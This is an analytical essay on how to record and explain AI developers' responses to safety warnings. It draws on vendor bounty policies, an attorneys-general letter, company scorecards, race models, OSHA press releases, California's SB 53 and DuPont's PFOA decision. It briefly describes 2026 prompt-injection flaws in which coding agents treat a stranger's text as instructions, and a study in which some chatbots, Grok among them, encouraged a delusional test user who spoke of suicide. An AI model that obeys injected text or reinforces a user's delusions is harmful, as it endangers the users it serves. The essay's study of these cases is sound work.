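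Policies also change quickly. Using the Internet Archive and the change logs of bounty platforms, Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. The record should therefore include the policy in force when the warning arrived. A coder who reads today's policy may credit a developer with a channel that did not exist at the time, or blame it for an exclusion it had not yet adopted.

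### Two sets of flaws in coding agents

The flaws that Aonan Guan reported became public in April 2026. In August, the security company Novee presented another set of flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. Both sets come from the same general weakness, in which an agent treats text from a stranger as an instruction. The table uses The Next Web for the April flaws and Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, for the August ones.

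| Published | Developer | Bounty | Fix | CVE | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | $100 | Documentation change | None | None |
| April | Google | Undisclosed sum | Not reported | None | None |
| April | GitHub | $500 | Not reported | None | None |
| August | Anthropic | Not reported | Several patches | One | The public CVE entry |
| August | Google | Not reported | Stricter trust rules when the agent runs unattended | Not reported | Not reported |
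| August | OpenAI | Not reported | Changes to its own code project | Not reported | Documentation calls the file involved untrusted |

"None" means the source states that something did not happen, and "not reported" means the source does not mention it. The Next Web, for example, states that the three companies assigned no CVEs, while Underhill does not mention bounties. If both cells were blank, Anthropic would seem to have paid a bounty for the April flaw but not for the August one.

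On the response scale, Anthropic gets a 2 for April. Google and GitHub get a 1 because each paid for the report but neither has a documented fix. For August, OpenAI gets a 3 because it protected its own project while the researchers warned that other organisations with similar setups might still be vulnerable. Anthropic and Google get at least a 3, and a 4 would require a new test. Most response times are missing. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and paid in November. GitHub paid in March 2026, but The Next Web doesn't give the dates when GitHub and Google received the report.

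Anthropic may have responded differently in August than in April because its circumstances had changed, not because it took security more seriously. The severity of the flaws doesn't obviously explain the change, since Anthropic had rated Guan's flaw 9.4 out of 10. But Novee had demonstrated its attacks on the companies' own code projects with default settings, so the companies themselves were at risk, and it was about to present the attacks at a large conference. Anthropic had also received bad press over the April flaws by then. The Next Web notes that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents, so a missing CVE may only mean that staff did not think this kind of flaw called for one.

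Google first made a quiet payment and later gave a severity rating of 10.0, the maximum. Any of these explanations could account for that change. Only Anthropic and Google appear in both sets, and two observations of each are far too few to show which explanation is right.

### The attorneys general's letter

A letter to many companies at once comes closer to the ideal of a single warning. On 9 December 2025, a coalition of 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users, feed their delusions or have harmful conversations with children. The attorneys general cited several deaths, warned that the companies might be breaking state law, and asked them to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026, 38 days later.

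The letter names both Luka and Replika, but Luka makes Replika, so the 13 addressees are 12 developers. With one row per developer and 16 safeguards in each row, the record has 192 cells.

Many of those cells will stay at N whatever the companies do. The attorneys general wanted companies to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and to tie managers' performance reviews to safety. An outsider can't see either. At least five safeguards, however, consist of something public:

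- a permanent on-screen warning about harmful outputs
- published timelines for detecting and responding to them
- public reporting on datasets and on areas where models may show bias
- a public commitment to release safety test results before a launch
- a published protocol for reporting dangerous conversations to police, parents or health professionals

If a thorough search finds no such publication, the coder can enter 0 rather than N, because a commitment must be published to count as public. Outsiders can test two other safeguards, one on illegal outputs for children's accounts and one on adapting conversations to a user's age. A coder who sorts the safeguards this way before searching will know which empty cells are evidence that a safeguard is missing.

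The companies said little publicly. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate, and called that work "neither simple nor political". Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. In a fuller statement reported by Friedman (2025) in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, OpenAI added that it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm such conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Perplexity said whether it would adopt the 16 safeguards.

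OpenAI's statement earns a 1. Perplexity's is harder to classify, since one coder might read it as an acknowledgement and another as a polite refusal. The rules should settle such cases beforehand. How Google's response is recorded can depend on the reporter. ConsumerAffairs reports that Google declined to comment, while Friedman reports that it had not answered by the time of publication. Neither account describes what Google did with its chatbot, so the code for action is N in both.

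The attorneys general asked the companies to email their answers to four named officials, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) mentions a request for meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Any formal answers the companies sent do not appear to be public, so the public record doesn't show whether a company promised all 16 safeguards or sent a letter from its lawyers denying everything.

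Later events show that companies do talk to the states in private. Mondaq reports that 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about sexual images in January 2026 and thanked the company for a recent meeting on its efforts to prevent them. The meeting concerned a different hazard, but outsiders would not have known of it without the letter. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, had been negotiating with states that had investigated it since 2024. UA.News' *40 US state AGs demand Character.AI data protections* reports that the talks ended without agreement. This became public only after the company had filed for bankruptcy.

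Each of these discoveries should get a new, dated entry in the record, with the old one left in place, so that later readers can see what was knowable when. Litigation may produce more of them. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it was cooperating with an investigation by a group of attorneys general (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*). In October eight states sued the company, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). One was West Virginia, which had helped lead the December letter, so OpenAI's reply may yet come out as evidence in court.

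National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) reports that Character Technologies was about to sell its assets in bankruptcy by 14 October 2026, when 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. The company's row should end on the date it stopped controlling the product, because any safeguard a buyer adds afterwards is another company's action. Deleting the row would be worse, because companies that fail may differ systematically from those that survive.

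The companies had also received an earlier letter. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists the same 13 recipients for a letter of 25 August about sexual conversations with children. According to ConsumerAffairs, that letter made no specific demands, but its recipients could hardly have been surprised by the December letter. Other pressures arrived at about the same time as the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* dates the start of a Californian investigation into xAI to 14 January 2026, two days before the deadline. If xAI added a safeguard that week, the December letter would be only one of several possible reasons.

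### Scorecards that measure disclosure

Published scorecards of AI companies may not be a good way to fill the many gaps in the record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored them using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

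A score of 0 on an indicator means that the search found no sufficient public documentation, so it covers both N and 0 on the response scale. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The problem is most serious for the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to describe how they guard these files. Some of the zeros surely reflect poor security, but we can't tell which from the scores.

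Some high scores are also uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks on marking AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. A record of responses needs a "not applicable" code for such cases, so that a developer with no exposure to a risk doesn't appear diligent in addressing it. Apple was at a disadvantage because it signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15 months.

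Wang and colleagues followed good practice by having two people independently score all 480 pairs of company and indicator. The two agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. If each scorer gave a 1 in 53% of cases, the average of the final scores, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.51, well below the 0.816 in the study of vendors' policies. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children". The scorers settled every disagreement by discussion, but a different team might have settled many of them differently.

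The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, which included press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth to seventh. Answering lets a company supply favourable evidence, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it, and the institute gives other reasons for xAI's grade, such as gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities. The institute acknowledges that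 it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the index overall, but below them in the section on current harms, where it got a D- and they each got a C-. That section depends least on what companies publish about themselves, and it uses benchmark results as well as incidents and military work. Benchmark results of this kind are useful in a record of responses because an outsider can repeat the tests after a warning. An overall grade is much less useful because it can rise either when a company fixes something or when it starts to write about what it was already doing.

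### Checking release dates

Direct tests avoid the problem of disclosure, but they can mislead in other ways. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Luke Nicholls and colleagues tested how five models responded to a fictional user called Lee, whose delusions grew over 116 turns of conversation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant recognised the danger and steered Lee towards safety. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o did not, and Grok encouraged him when he talked about suicide.

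The study appeared on 15 April 2026, three months after the attorneys general's deadline, and tested the behaviour they had complained about. All four companies involved had received the letter. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI had acted on the letter while Google and xAI had not.

The release dates rule that out. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Google, xAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before the letter. (*SimAI* (2026), a study of simulated chatbot users, dates Anthropic's technical report on Opus 4.5 to that month in its reference list.) OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, two days after the letter, too soon to have trained a model in response.

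GPT-5.2 may still have been a response to earlier warnings. It behaved so differently from GPT-4o that Nicholls and colleagues called the change a substantial achievement. By December, OpenAI had received the August letter and faced several lawsuits over deaths, including one that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed on 26 August. OpenAI may also have found the fault in its own tests. The improvement should be recorded in the rows for those earlier warnings, with the cause left open.

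Nicholls argued that the gap between models shows that the danger results from engineering and alignment choices rather than a flaw in the technology. It is fair to infer that the danger can be avoided, since two companies had avoided it, but this doesn't explain why the others had not. The study is also a warning, and IBTimes UK found that none of the four companies had publicly responded to it, so each should get a new row that starts on 15 April, with an N.

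To find out whether the December letter changed anything, an investigator would need results from the same test on models from before and after it. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) provides some of the earlier results. It tested 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in November and December 2025, using a script of 30 messages, one a day, in which a stressed and isolated user drifts towards psychosis. Anyone could now send the same messages to later models from these companies. Including DeepSeek makes the comparison more useful because it did not receive the letter. If its models improved as much as the others, the letter would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

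A baseline is easier to collect when the warning is new. In December 2026, 21 prosecutors sent letters about gun violence to ten companies, including DeepSeek and Snap. WSOC-TV reports that the prosecutors had already noted that OpenAI's policies did not specifically mention firearms and that it had no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user revealed a plan to harm others. Someone who saves all ten companies' policies this month and runs a fixed set of test conversations on their current models will be able to date any later change at each company.

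## Ruling out exposure, cost and legal pressure

Two developers with the same beliefs and values may still respond differently to a warning because they differ in exposure, the fixes still available, costs, their lead over rivals or their legal obligations. Outsiders can check several of these explanations without knowing what anyone at the companies believed, so it makes sense to start with them.

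### Whether the hazard exists and can still be fixed

A warning about biological weapons matters to a developer only if its model is capable enough to help someone make one. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company added a classifier against this risk in mid-2025, when tests showed its models were getting close to the point where they might be dangerous. The classifier is a second system that detects and blocks harmful output. A developer with a much weaker model could have read the same evidence and cared just as much without adding a classifier.

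Testers can check this by running the same requests on both products, in the versions available when the warning arrived. They should separate refusals from wrong answers, because a model that refuses may have dangerous knowledge behind a safeguard, whereas one that tries to help and gets the science wrong leaves its developer much less to guard. They also need to make enough attempts before trusting a result that shows no successful attacks. If an attack works 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of missing it. If it works 3% of the time, the chance falls to 5%.

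Some developers have the hazard but can no longer remove it. The clearest case is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company can update the safety policies on its own services faster than it could retrain a classifier. But it has also released its gpt-oss models under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and it can't add a filter to copies that other people already have. If one warning applied to both, OpenAI might fix its own services within days and only publish advice about the gpt-oss models, even though the same staff, with the same beliefs and values, chose both responses.

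A record of responses should therefore include the strongest response that was still possible when the warning arrived. A documentation change means something different if the developer could have withdrawn its product. A developer that released its model's weights chose to do so knowing that it could not take them back. That limit can explain why it did nothing after the warning, but not why it released the weights. The release therefore needs its own row in the record, along with whatever the developer knew about the hazard at the time.

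### What a safeguard costs

Developers rarely publish what their safeguards cost, but two figures are public. Amodei writes that bioweapons classifiers account for close to 5% of total inference costs (the cost of running models for users) in some of Anthropic's models. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches it used up to 16% of total compute for safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy to judge whether content is allowed.

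These figures don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety. Anthropic's figure covers one hazard, while OpenAI's covers every policy its safety model applies, including those on self-harm and on generated images and video. The two percentages are also shares of different totals. OpenAI's 16% is a peak, because the company often launches with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. To save money, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look.

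The same share can be a minor expense for one developer and a serious one for another. The table applies both percentages to the running costs of two invented developers.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000m | $10m |
| Running costs, safeguards included | $500m | $9m |
| Margin | $500m | $1m |
| Safeguards at 5% of running costs | $25m | $0.45m |
| Margin if it dropped them | $525m | $1.45m |
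| Safeguards at 16% of running costs | $80m | $1.44m |
| Margin if it dropped them | $580m | $2.44m |

At 5%, dropping the safeguards would raise the large developer's margin by a twentieth and the small developer's by almost half. At 16%, dropping them would more than double the small developer's margin.

Some costs don't shrink with company size. Suppose each developer also needs $5 million a year for specialists who design the tests and investigate suspicious users. At the 5% rate, the total is then $30 million for the large developer and $5.45 million for the small one, which is more than half the small developer's revenue. If the possible harm is proportional to how much people use the models, the small developer's action threshold is about ten times as high as the large one's, even though both give the harm the same weight.

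A claim that a safeguard costs too much is easier to check when the safeguard becomes cheaper. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released two free safety models that other developers can use with their own policies. After that, a small developer could no longer cite the cost of building such a system from scratch, though it could still cite the cost of running one, since OpenAI warns that the models can need a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still do better. If another developer with similar or thinner margins runs the safeguard, cost alone is a poor explanation for the first developer's inaction.

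### Position in a race

Amodei notes that not every company has bioweapons classifiers and that those that do are not required to keep them. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which each company can cut its costs by removing its classifiers, although all would be better off if everyone kept them. A developer's caution may therefore depend partly on what its rivals do.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e,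 where e stands for enmity. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0, and no more than a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To win instead, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its payoff. The two options are equally good when

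s = Δ / e

so this is the most safety the leader can afford without tempting the second team to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80%. The leader wants the same things in both cases and has the same beliefs about how safety affects the risk.

Position matters in a different way when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses

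s = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.8 and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2. An outsider who saw only these choices might conclude that the first team was far more responsible, although the two have identical values.

In the model, information about rivals can also make teams less careful. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, and is the same if everyone knows both. A warning that describes a dangerous ability in a rival's new AI model may therefore give a developer both evidence about the hazard and news that the rival is close behind.

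This result comes from a theoretical model that differs from the real market in important ways. Developers sell many products side by side, so a company that comes second still earns money. Enmity is also hard to classify. A developer may dread a rival's success because it would lose customers (an incentive) or because its leaders want the credit (closer to a value). The result still gives a reason to check whether a developer tests its AI models for longer when it has a clear lead than when a rival has just caught up. If it does, a difference in caution between that developer and a trailing one is weak evidence about their values.

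### Changing the incentive while the information stays the same

These checks rule out some explanations, but they don't measure how strongly incentives affect developers. An investigator who wants to measure that needs a case in which the incentive changed while knowledge of the hazard stayed the same. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI developers, but researchers have found good cases in software security and workplace safety.

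Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly vendors fix flaws before and after public disclosure. They estimated that disclosure makes a vendor that has not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. A vendor that has received a private report already knows about the flaw before disclosure.

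A simpler comparison of their data seems to point the other way. The Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 remained unpatched, and the plot did not support the common belief that publicity speeds up patches. But the publicly and privately reported flaws may have differed. If researchers tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors patch those first, private reports will appear to work faster even if publicity speeds up the patch for any given flaw. Anyone who compares AI developers' responses to public and private warnings will have the same problem.

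Disclosure also changes more than the vendor's incentives. It embarrasses the vendor, but it also tells attackers about the flaw, which makes harm more likely. A vendor would therefore hurry to fix the flaw whether it cared only about its reputation or only about its users. The same reasoning applies when someone publishes a jailbreak.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied a kind of publicity that doesn't help attackers. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations, usually if the penalty reached an unannounced cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, so comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff is close to running an experiment in which OSHA chooses at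 random which ones to publicise.

Johnson looked mainly at the neighbours of these workplaces. In a 2017 draft, Johnson found that a penalty above the cutoff made a press release 26 percentage points more likely. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Because crossing the cutoff led to an additional press release in only about a quarter of cases, the effect of a press release itself is larger, at roughly 1.7 fewer violations per inspection (0.45 divided by 0.26). This is a 73% drop from the comparison group's average of 2.36. Inspections prompted by deaths or other serious accidents also fell by 47% among neighbours of workplaces above the cutoff. In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

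Among the neighbours, violations that the press release did not mention fell at least as much as those it did. This suggests that the neighbours did not improve just because managers learned from the press release that particular hazards existed or that OSHA was cracking down on them. The publicised workplaces also improved compared with others that had received almost the same fine, although they had nothing to learn about OSHA's fines from their own press release.

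Where unions were relatively common, a press release also led to 3.9 fewer violations, but Johnson found no improvement where they were rare. This suggests that employers feared their workers' reaction. According to Johnson, quoted by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told OSHA's former director that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine. Regions with strong unions differ from other regions in many ways, so the union result is weaker evidence than the cutoff result. A press release may also have worked partly as a reminder.

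Johnson's study is good evidence that incentives can greatly change safety behaviour within a few months, without any obvious change in what managers value. It also shows that many employers could have complied earlier, since they did once somebody was watching. It doesn't show which employers cared least, because it estimates an average effect across many workplaces.

### Laws that could serve as a test

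New laws can change developers' incentives on a known date. The most promising American example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, though National Law Review reports that some provisions do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework and updating it every year. The law is about catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures 50 or more people, or expert-level help with a biological weapon. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* adds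 that developers must report certain critical safety incidents and that the law protects whistleblowers.

Too few developers have revenue near SB 53's limit to compare those just above it with those just below. Johnson could make that kind of comparison at OSHA's cutoff because 1,204 inspections had penalties within $10,000 of it, but only a handful of companies train models large enough for SB 53 to apply. A better comparison is between hazards the law covers, such as help with biological weapons, and hazards it doesn't, such as a chatbot that encourages one user's delusions. If a developer responded faster to warnings about catastrophic risks after January 2026 but no faster to other warnings, the law would be a plausible cause.

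Such a comparison would have to rely on tests of the products. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents, so documentation changes would increase even if the products stayed the same. Developers could also have begun to comply in September 2025, or earlier if they expected the law to pass. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry, and that it lost safety and liability provisions. Some of the companies under study therefore helped decide how strong the incentive would be, which OSHA's workplaces did not.

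The EU's AI Act offers a neater test because, as adopted in 2024, it imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025 but allows the European Commission to fine them only from 2 August 2026. It covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties are for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's limit. A developer that ignored a duty for a year and complied in August 2026 probably knew about the duty and responded to the threat of a fine, although it may have needed the year to prepare. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an investigator could also compare one company's older and newer models.

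Other legal changes make both tests harder. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those that New York and Illinois have since enacted. In September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws, on independent audits of AI systems. On 18 November the state published proposals for further AI safety legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). The common method of comparing states that adopted a law early with states that adopted it late works badly here because the same few developers sell their models in all of them. An experiment that varies the legal wording of a warning would not depend on when the laws changed.

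Smaller developers can serve as a limited comparison group, since SB 53 mostly does not apply to them. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. Because small developers also differ from large ones in exposure, costs and competitive position, the comparison would mainly show whether all developers changed their behaviour at the same time.

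### Matching products and comparing hazards

Where no law or cutoff helps, an investigator can compare developers with similar products. Two coding agents that run on users' computers, read files from strangers and serve similar numbers of customers have roughly the same exposure and the same feasible fixes. If their developers are also similar in size and subject to the same laws, a difference in their responses is more likely to reflect what they believe or value. It may still reflect something the investigator did not match, such as a contract with a large customer or a temporary shortage of security staff.

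Matching can also hide the difference an investigator is looking for. Suppose a developer cares little about harm and so releases its model with open weights, no age limit and no monitoring. If an investigator compares it only with developers that made the same choices, they may all care little about harm and respond in much the same way. It is safer to match on things the developer didn't choose with safety in mind, such as the programming languages its product supports, and to record the safety-related choices as responses too.

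A second approach is to compare one developer's responses to several hazards, which keeps the company's size, leadership and general attitude to safety roughly constant. If a developer fixes data leaks within a week but leaves jailbreaks open for months, a general staff shortage is unlikely to be the reason. Its reporting policy may exclude jailbreaks.

But hazards also vary in severity. Amodei says he writes more about biology than about cyberattacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. If Anthropic spent more on biological risks than on cyberattacks, those two beliefs could explain the difference even if the company cared equally about the victims of both. Comparing hazards within one company also can't reveal indifference to all of them, because a developer that gives very little weight to any harm will treat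 hazards of equal size and cost alike, just as a conscientious developer will.

The two approaches work better together than alone. Suppose two matched developers both fix data leaks quickly, but only one acts on warnings about self-harm. The second developer's record on data leaks shows that it can act on warnings, and the first developer's record on self-harm shows that a fix exists at a bearable cost. That leaves explanations specific to the second developer and self-harm. It may think the problem is rare among its users, care less about this kind of harm, or lose more revenue from the fix than its rival does.

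### Whether incentives are values in disguise

One objection to treating cost separately from values is that no market forces a company to put its margin before people's lives, so a developer that skips a safeguard because it costs too much has shown what it values. Amodei's essay gives this objection some support. He writes that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins and that the company uses them because "using them is the right thing to do". If one company can accept the cost, others presumably could too.

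The objection is partly right. Suppose two developers both put the probability of a harm of 100 at 20% and give it a weight of 0.25. Under the decision rule, acting is worth 5 to each of them. If acting costs one developer 4 and the other 6, only the first acts. If their costs were swapped, only the second would act, so cost fully explains the difference between them. But a developer that gave the harm its full weight would value acting at 20 and would act at either cost. Values still explain why a cost of 6 was enough to stop the second developer. The first gives the harm the same low weight, and acted only because its cost was lower.

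Whether to blame incentives or values therefore depends on the question. Explaining why two developers responded differently requires finding what differs between them, and the objection doesn't help much with that. It is a good answer to the question of whether either developer behaved acceptably, which depends on how much weight each gave to the harm. An incentive is no excuse if a decent company would have resisted it.

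Developers also help create their own incentives by choosing their investors and business models and by lobbying over the laws that bind them. A developer that says competition prevents it from adding a safeguard should welcome a rule that makes all its rivals add it too. If it opposes every such rule, the excuse looks weaker, though it may honestly object to the wording or fear fixed costs that larger rivals can bear more easily. Support for a rule is ambiguous too. Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025 while saying it would prefer federal regulation. It may have acted on principle, but a company that already pays for safeguards also gains when the law makes its competitors do the same.

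## Finding out what a developer knew and believed

If exposure, cost and legal pressure can't explain why two developers responded differently, the remaining explanations are how likely each thought the harm was and how much it mattered to them. Beliefs are easier to investigate because people record them in test reports, emails and minutes, whereas they rarely write down how much they care about strangers. An outsider who knows what a developer believed can also infer from its inaction an upper limit on how much weight it gave the harm.

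### Six kinds of source

The table lists six kinds of source, strongest first. A source ranks higher if it dates from before anyone knew the outcome and if the company had little chance to shape it for an audience.

| Source | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of receipt | The warning reached the company by a certain date | Nobody may have read it, or the reader may have had no say in the decision |
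| Internal test results | Staff measured the hazard and got a certain result | The test may have been poor, or the result may never have left the team |
| Dated internal documents | What particular people told each other at the time | Lawyers choose which ones to show a court, and careful staff keep the worst out of writing |
| Testimony | What a witness remembers seeing or hearing | Memories change after a disaster, and a witness may have a grievance or a job to protect |
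| Surveys and forecasts of staff | How opinion varies, sometimes in probabilities | The people who answer may be untypical and may not include whoever decides |
| Public statements | What the company wants others to think it believes | The company writes them with customers, courts and regulators in mind |

Proof that a developer received a warning comes first because it is hard to dispute, but it establishes very little. HackerOne's confirmation proves that Cursor had Mindgard's report, but not that anyone who could order a fix had read it. Test results and internal documents are better evidence of what a developer believed, but they are also the easiest for a company to avoid creating. If there are none, the company may not have known about the problem, may have feared lawsuits or may have decided not to look.

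Testimony can fill such gaps, though it often mixes what a witness saw with what the witness concluded. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports on a trial in which four US states accused Meta of harming children through its social media products. A lawyer asked Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, for his perception of the company's attitude towards users under 13, and he told jurors that Instagram's was "don't ask, don't tell". Meta rejects the states' claims and says the evidence will show its commitment to safety. An email in which a manager told staff not to check ages would be much stronger evidence than Béjar's impression, but if he is right, few people would have written such an email.

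The ranking has exceptions. A company's public statement deserves more trust when it damages the company than when it makes it look good. Forecasts are better evidence when people commit to them before the result is known, as forecasters did before the laboratory trial discussed in the biological weapons case.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

Researchers rarely see a company's internal documents in bulk. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) draws on thousands from the chemical company DuPont, which was forced to hand them over to people suing it. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and for decades released it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. Shapira and Zingales wanted to know whether its executives had underestimated the harm or had understood it and found it profitable to continue.

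They chose one decision, made at a headquarters meeting in May 1984, and listed what people at the company knew by then. DuPont's chief toxicologist had found in the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, found that two had defects of the eyes and nostrils, and moved women out of the unit. In 1984 employees quietly collected samples of local tap water, which contained PFOA.

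The executives could stop using the chemical, keep using it and build an incinerator, or keep using it without one. They kept using it without an incinerator and more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, in 1984 dollars:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Health costs for 70,000 people living nearby | $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |
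| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |

DuPont actually paid more than $1.1 billion in penalties, but it paid most of that in 2005 or later. At the interest rates of 1984, a debt so far in the future was worth less than a tenth as much. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore have built the incinerator only if

π × $100 million > $18.8 million

where π is the chance of being caught and made to pay. This is the earlier decision rule with the weight on harm to others set to zero. The break-even chance is about 19%, and Shapira and Zingales find it hard to imagine that the executives thought it was higher.

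Their main reason is that exposing DuPont took four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case. Managers had not realised that their emails would be searchable. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring without proof of injury. The winning lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people. If the events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen 6.25% of the time.

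That argument is weaker than it looks, because 6.25% is the chance of exposure by one route, and there may have been others. The 19% also leaves out any loss of reputation. If the executives had expected to lose a further $100 million in business, the break-even chance would have been about 9%. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they can't confirm what chance the executives had in mind.

It is also uncertain what the executives believed about the harm, and those beliefs matter more for judging how much they cared. Suppose they expected no penalty. If they were certain that PFOA would do $369 million of harm and that the incinerator would prevent it, their refusal to spend $18.8 million implies a weight below 0.05. If they saw a one in ten chance of harm on that scale, their refusal implies only a weight below 0.51. Nobody in 1984 had the $369 million figure, which is based on health studies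 done decades later. The memo about the meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales attribute this to parts of the company not sharing what they knew, since the memo left out key findings. They conclude that the executives were aware of the potential risks, but that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone.

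DuPont set very low exposure limits for its own workers, and the executives at the meeting heard assurances that workers' exposure was below those limits. The memo contains no such assurance about the neighbours. DuPont would hardly have moved women out of the unit if it had thought PFOA harmless, so a difference in belief can't easily explain why the neighbours got less protection. But the workers were in closer contact with the chemical, and they could have traced an illness to the plant more easily than neighbours who drank the tap water.

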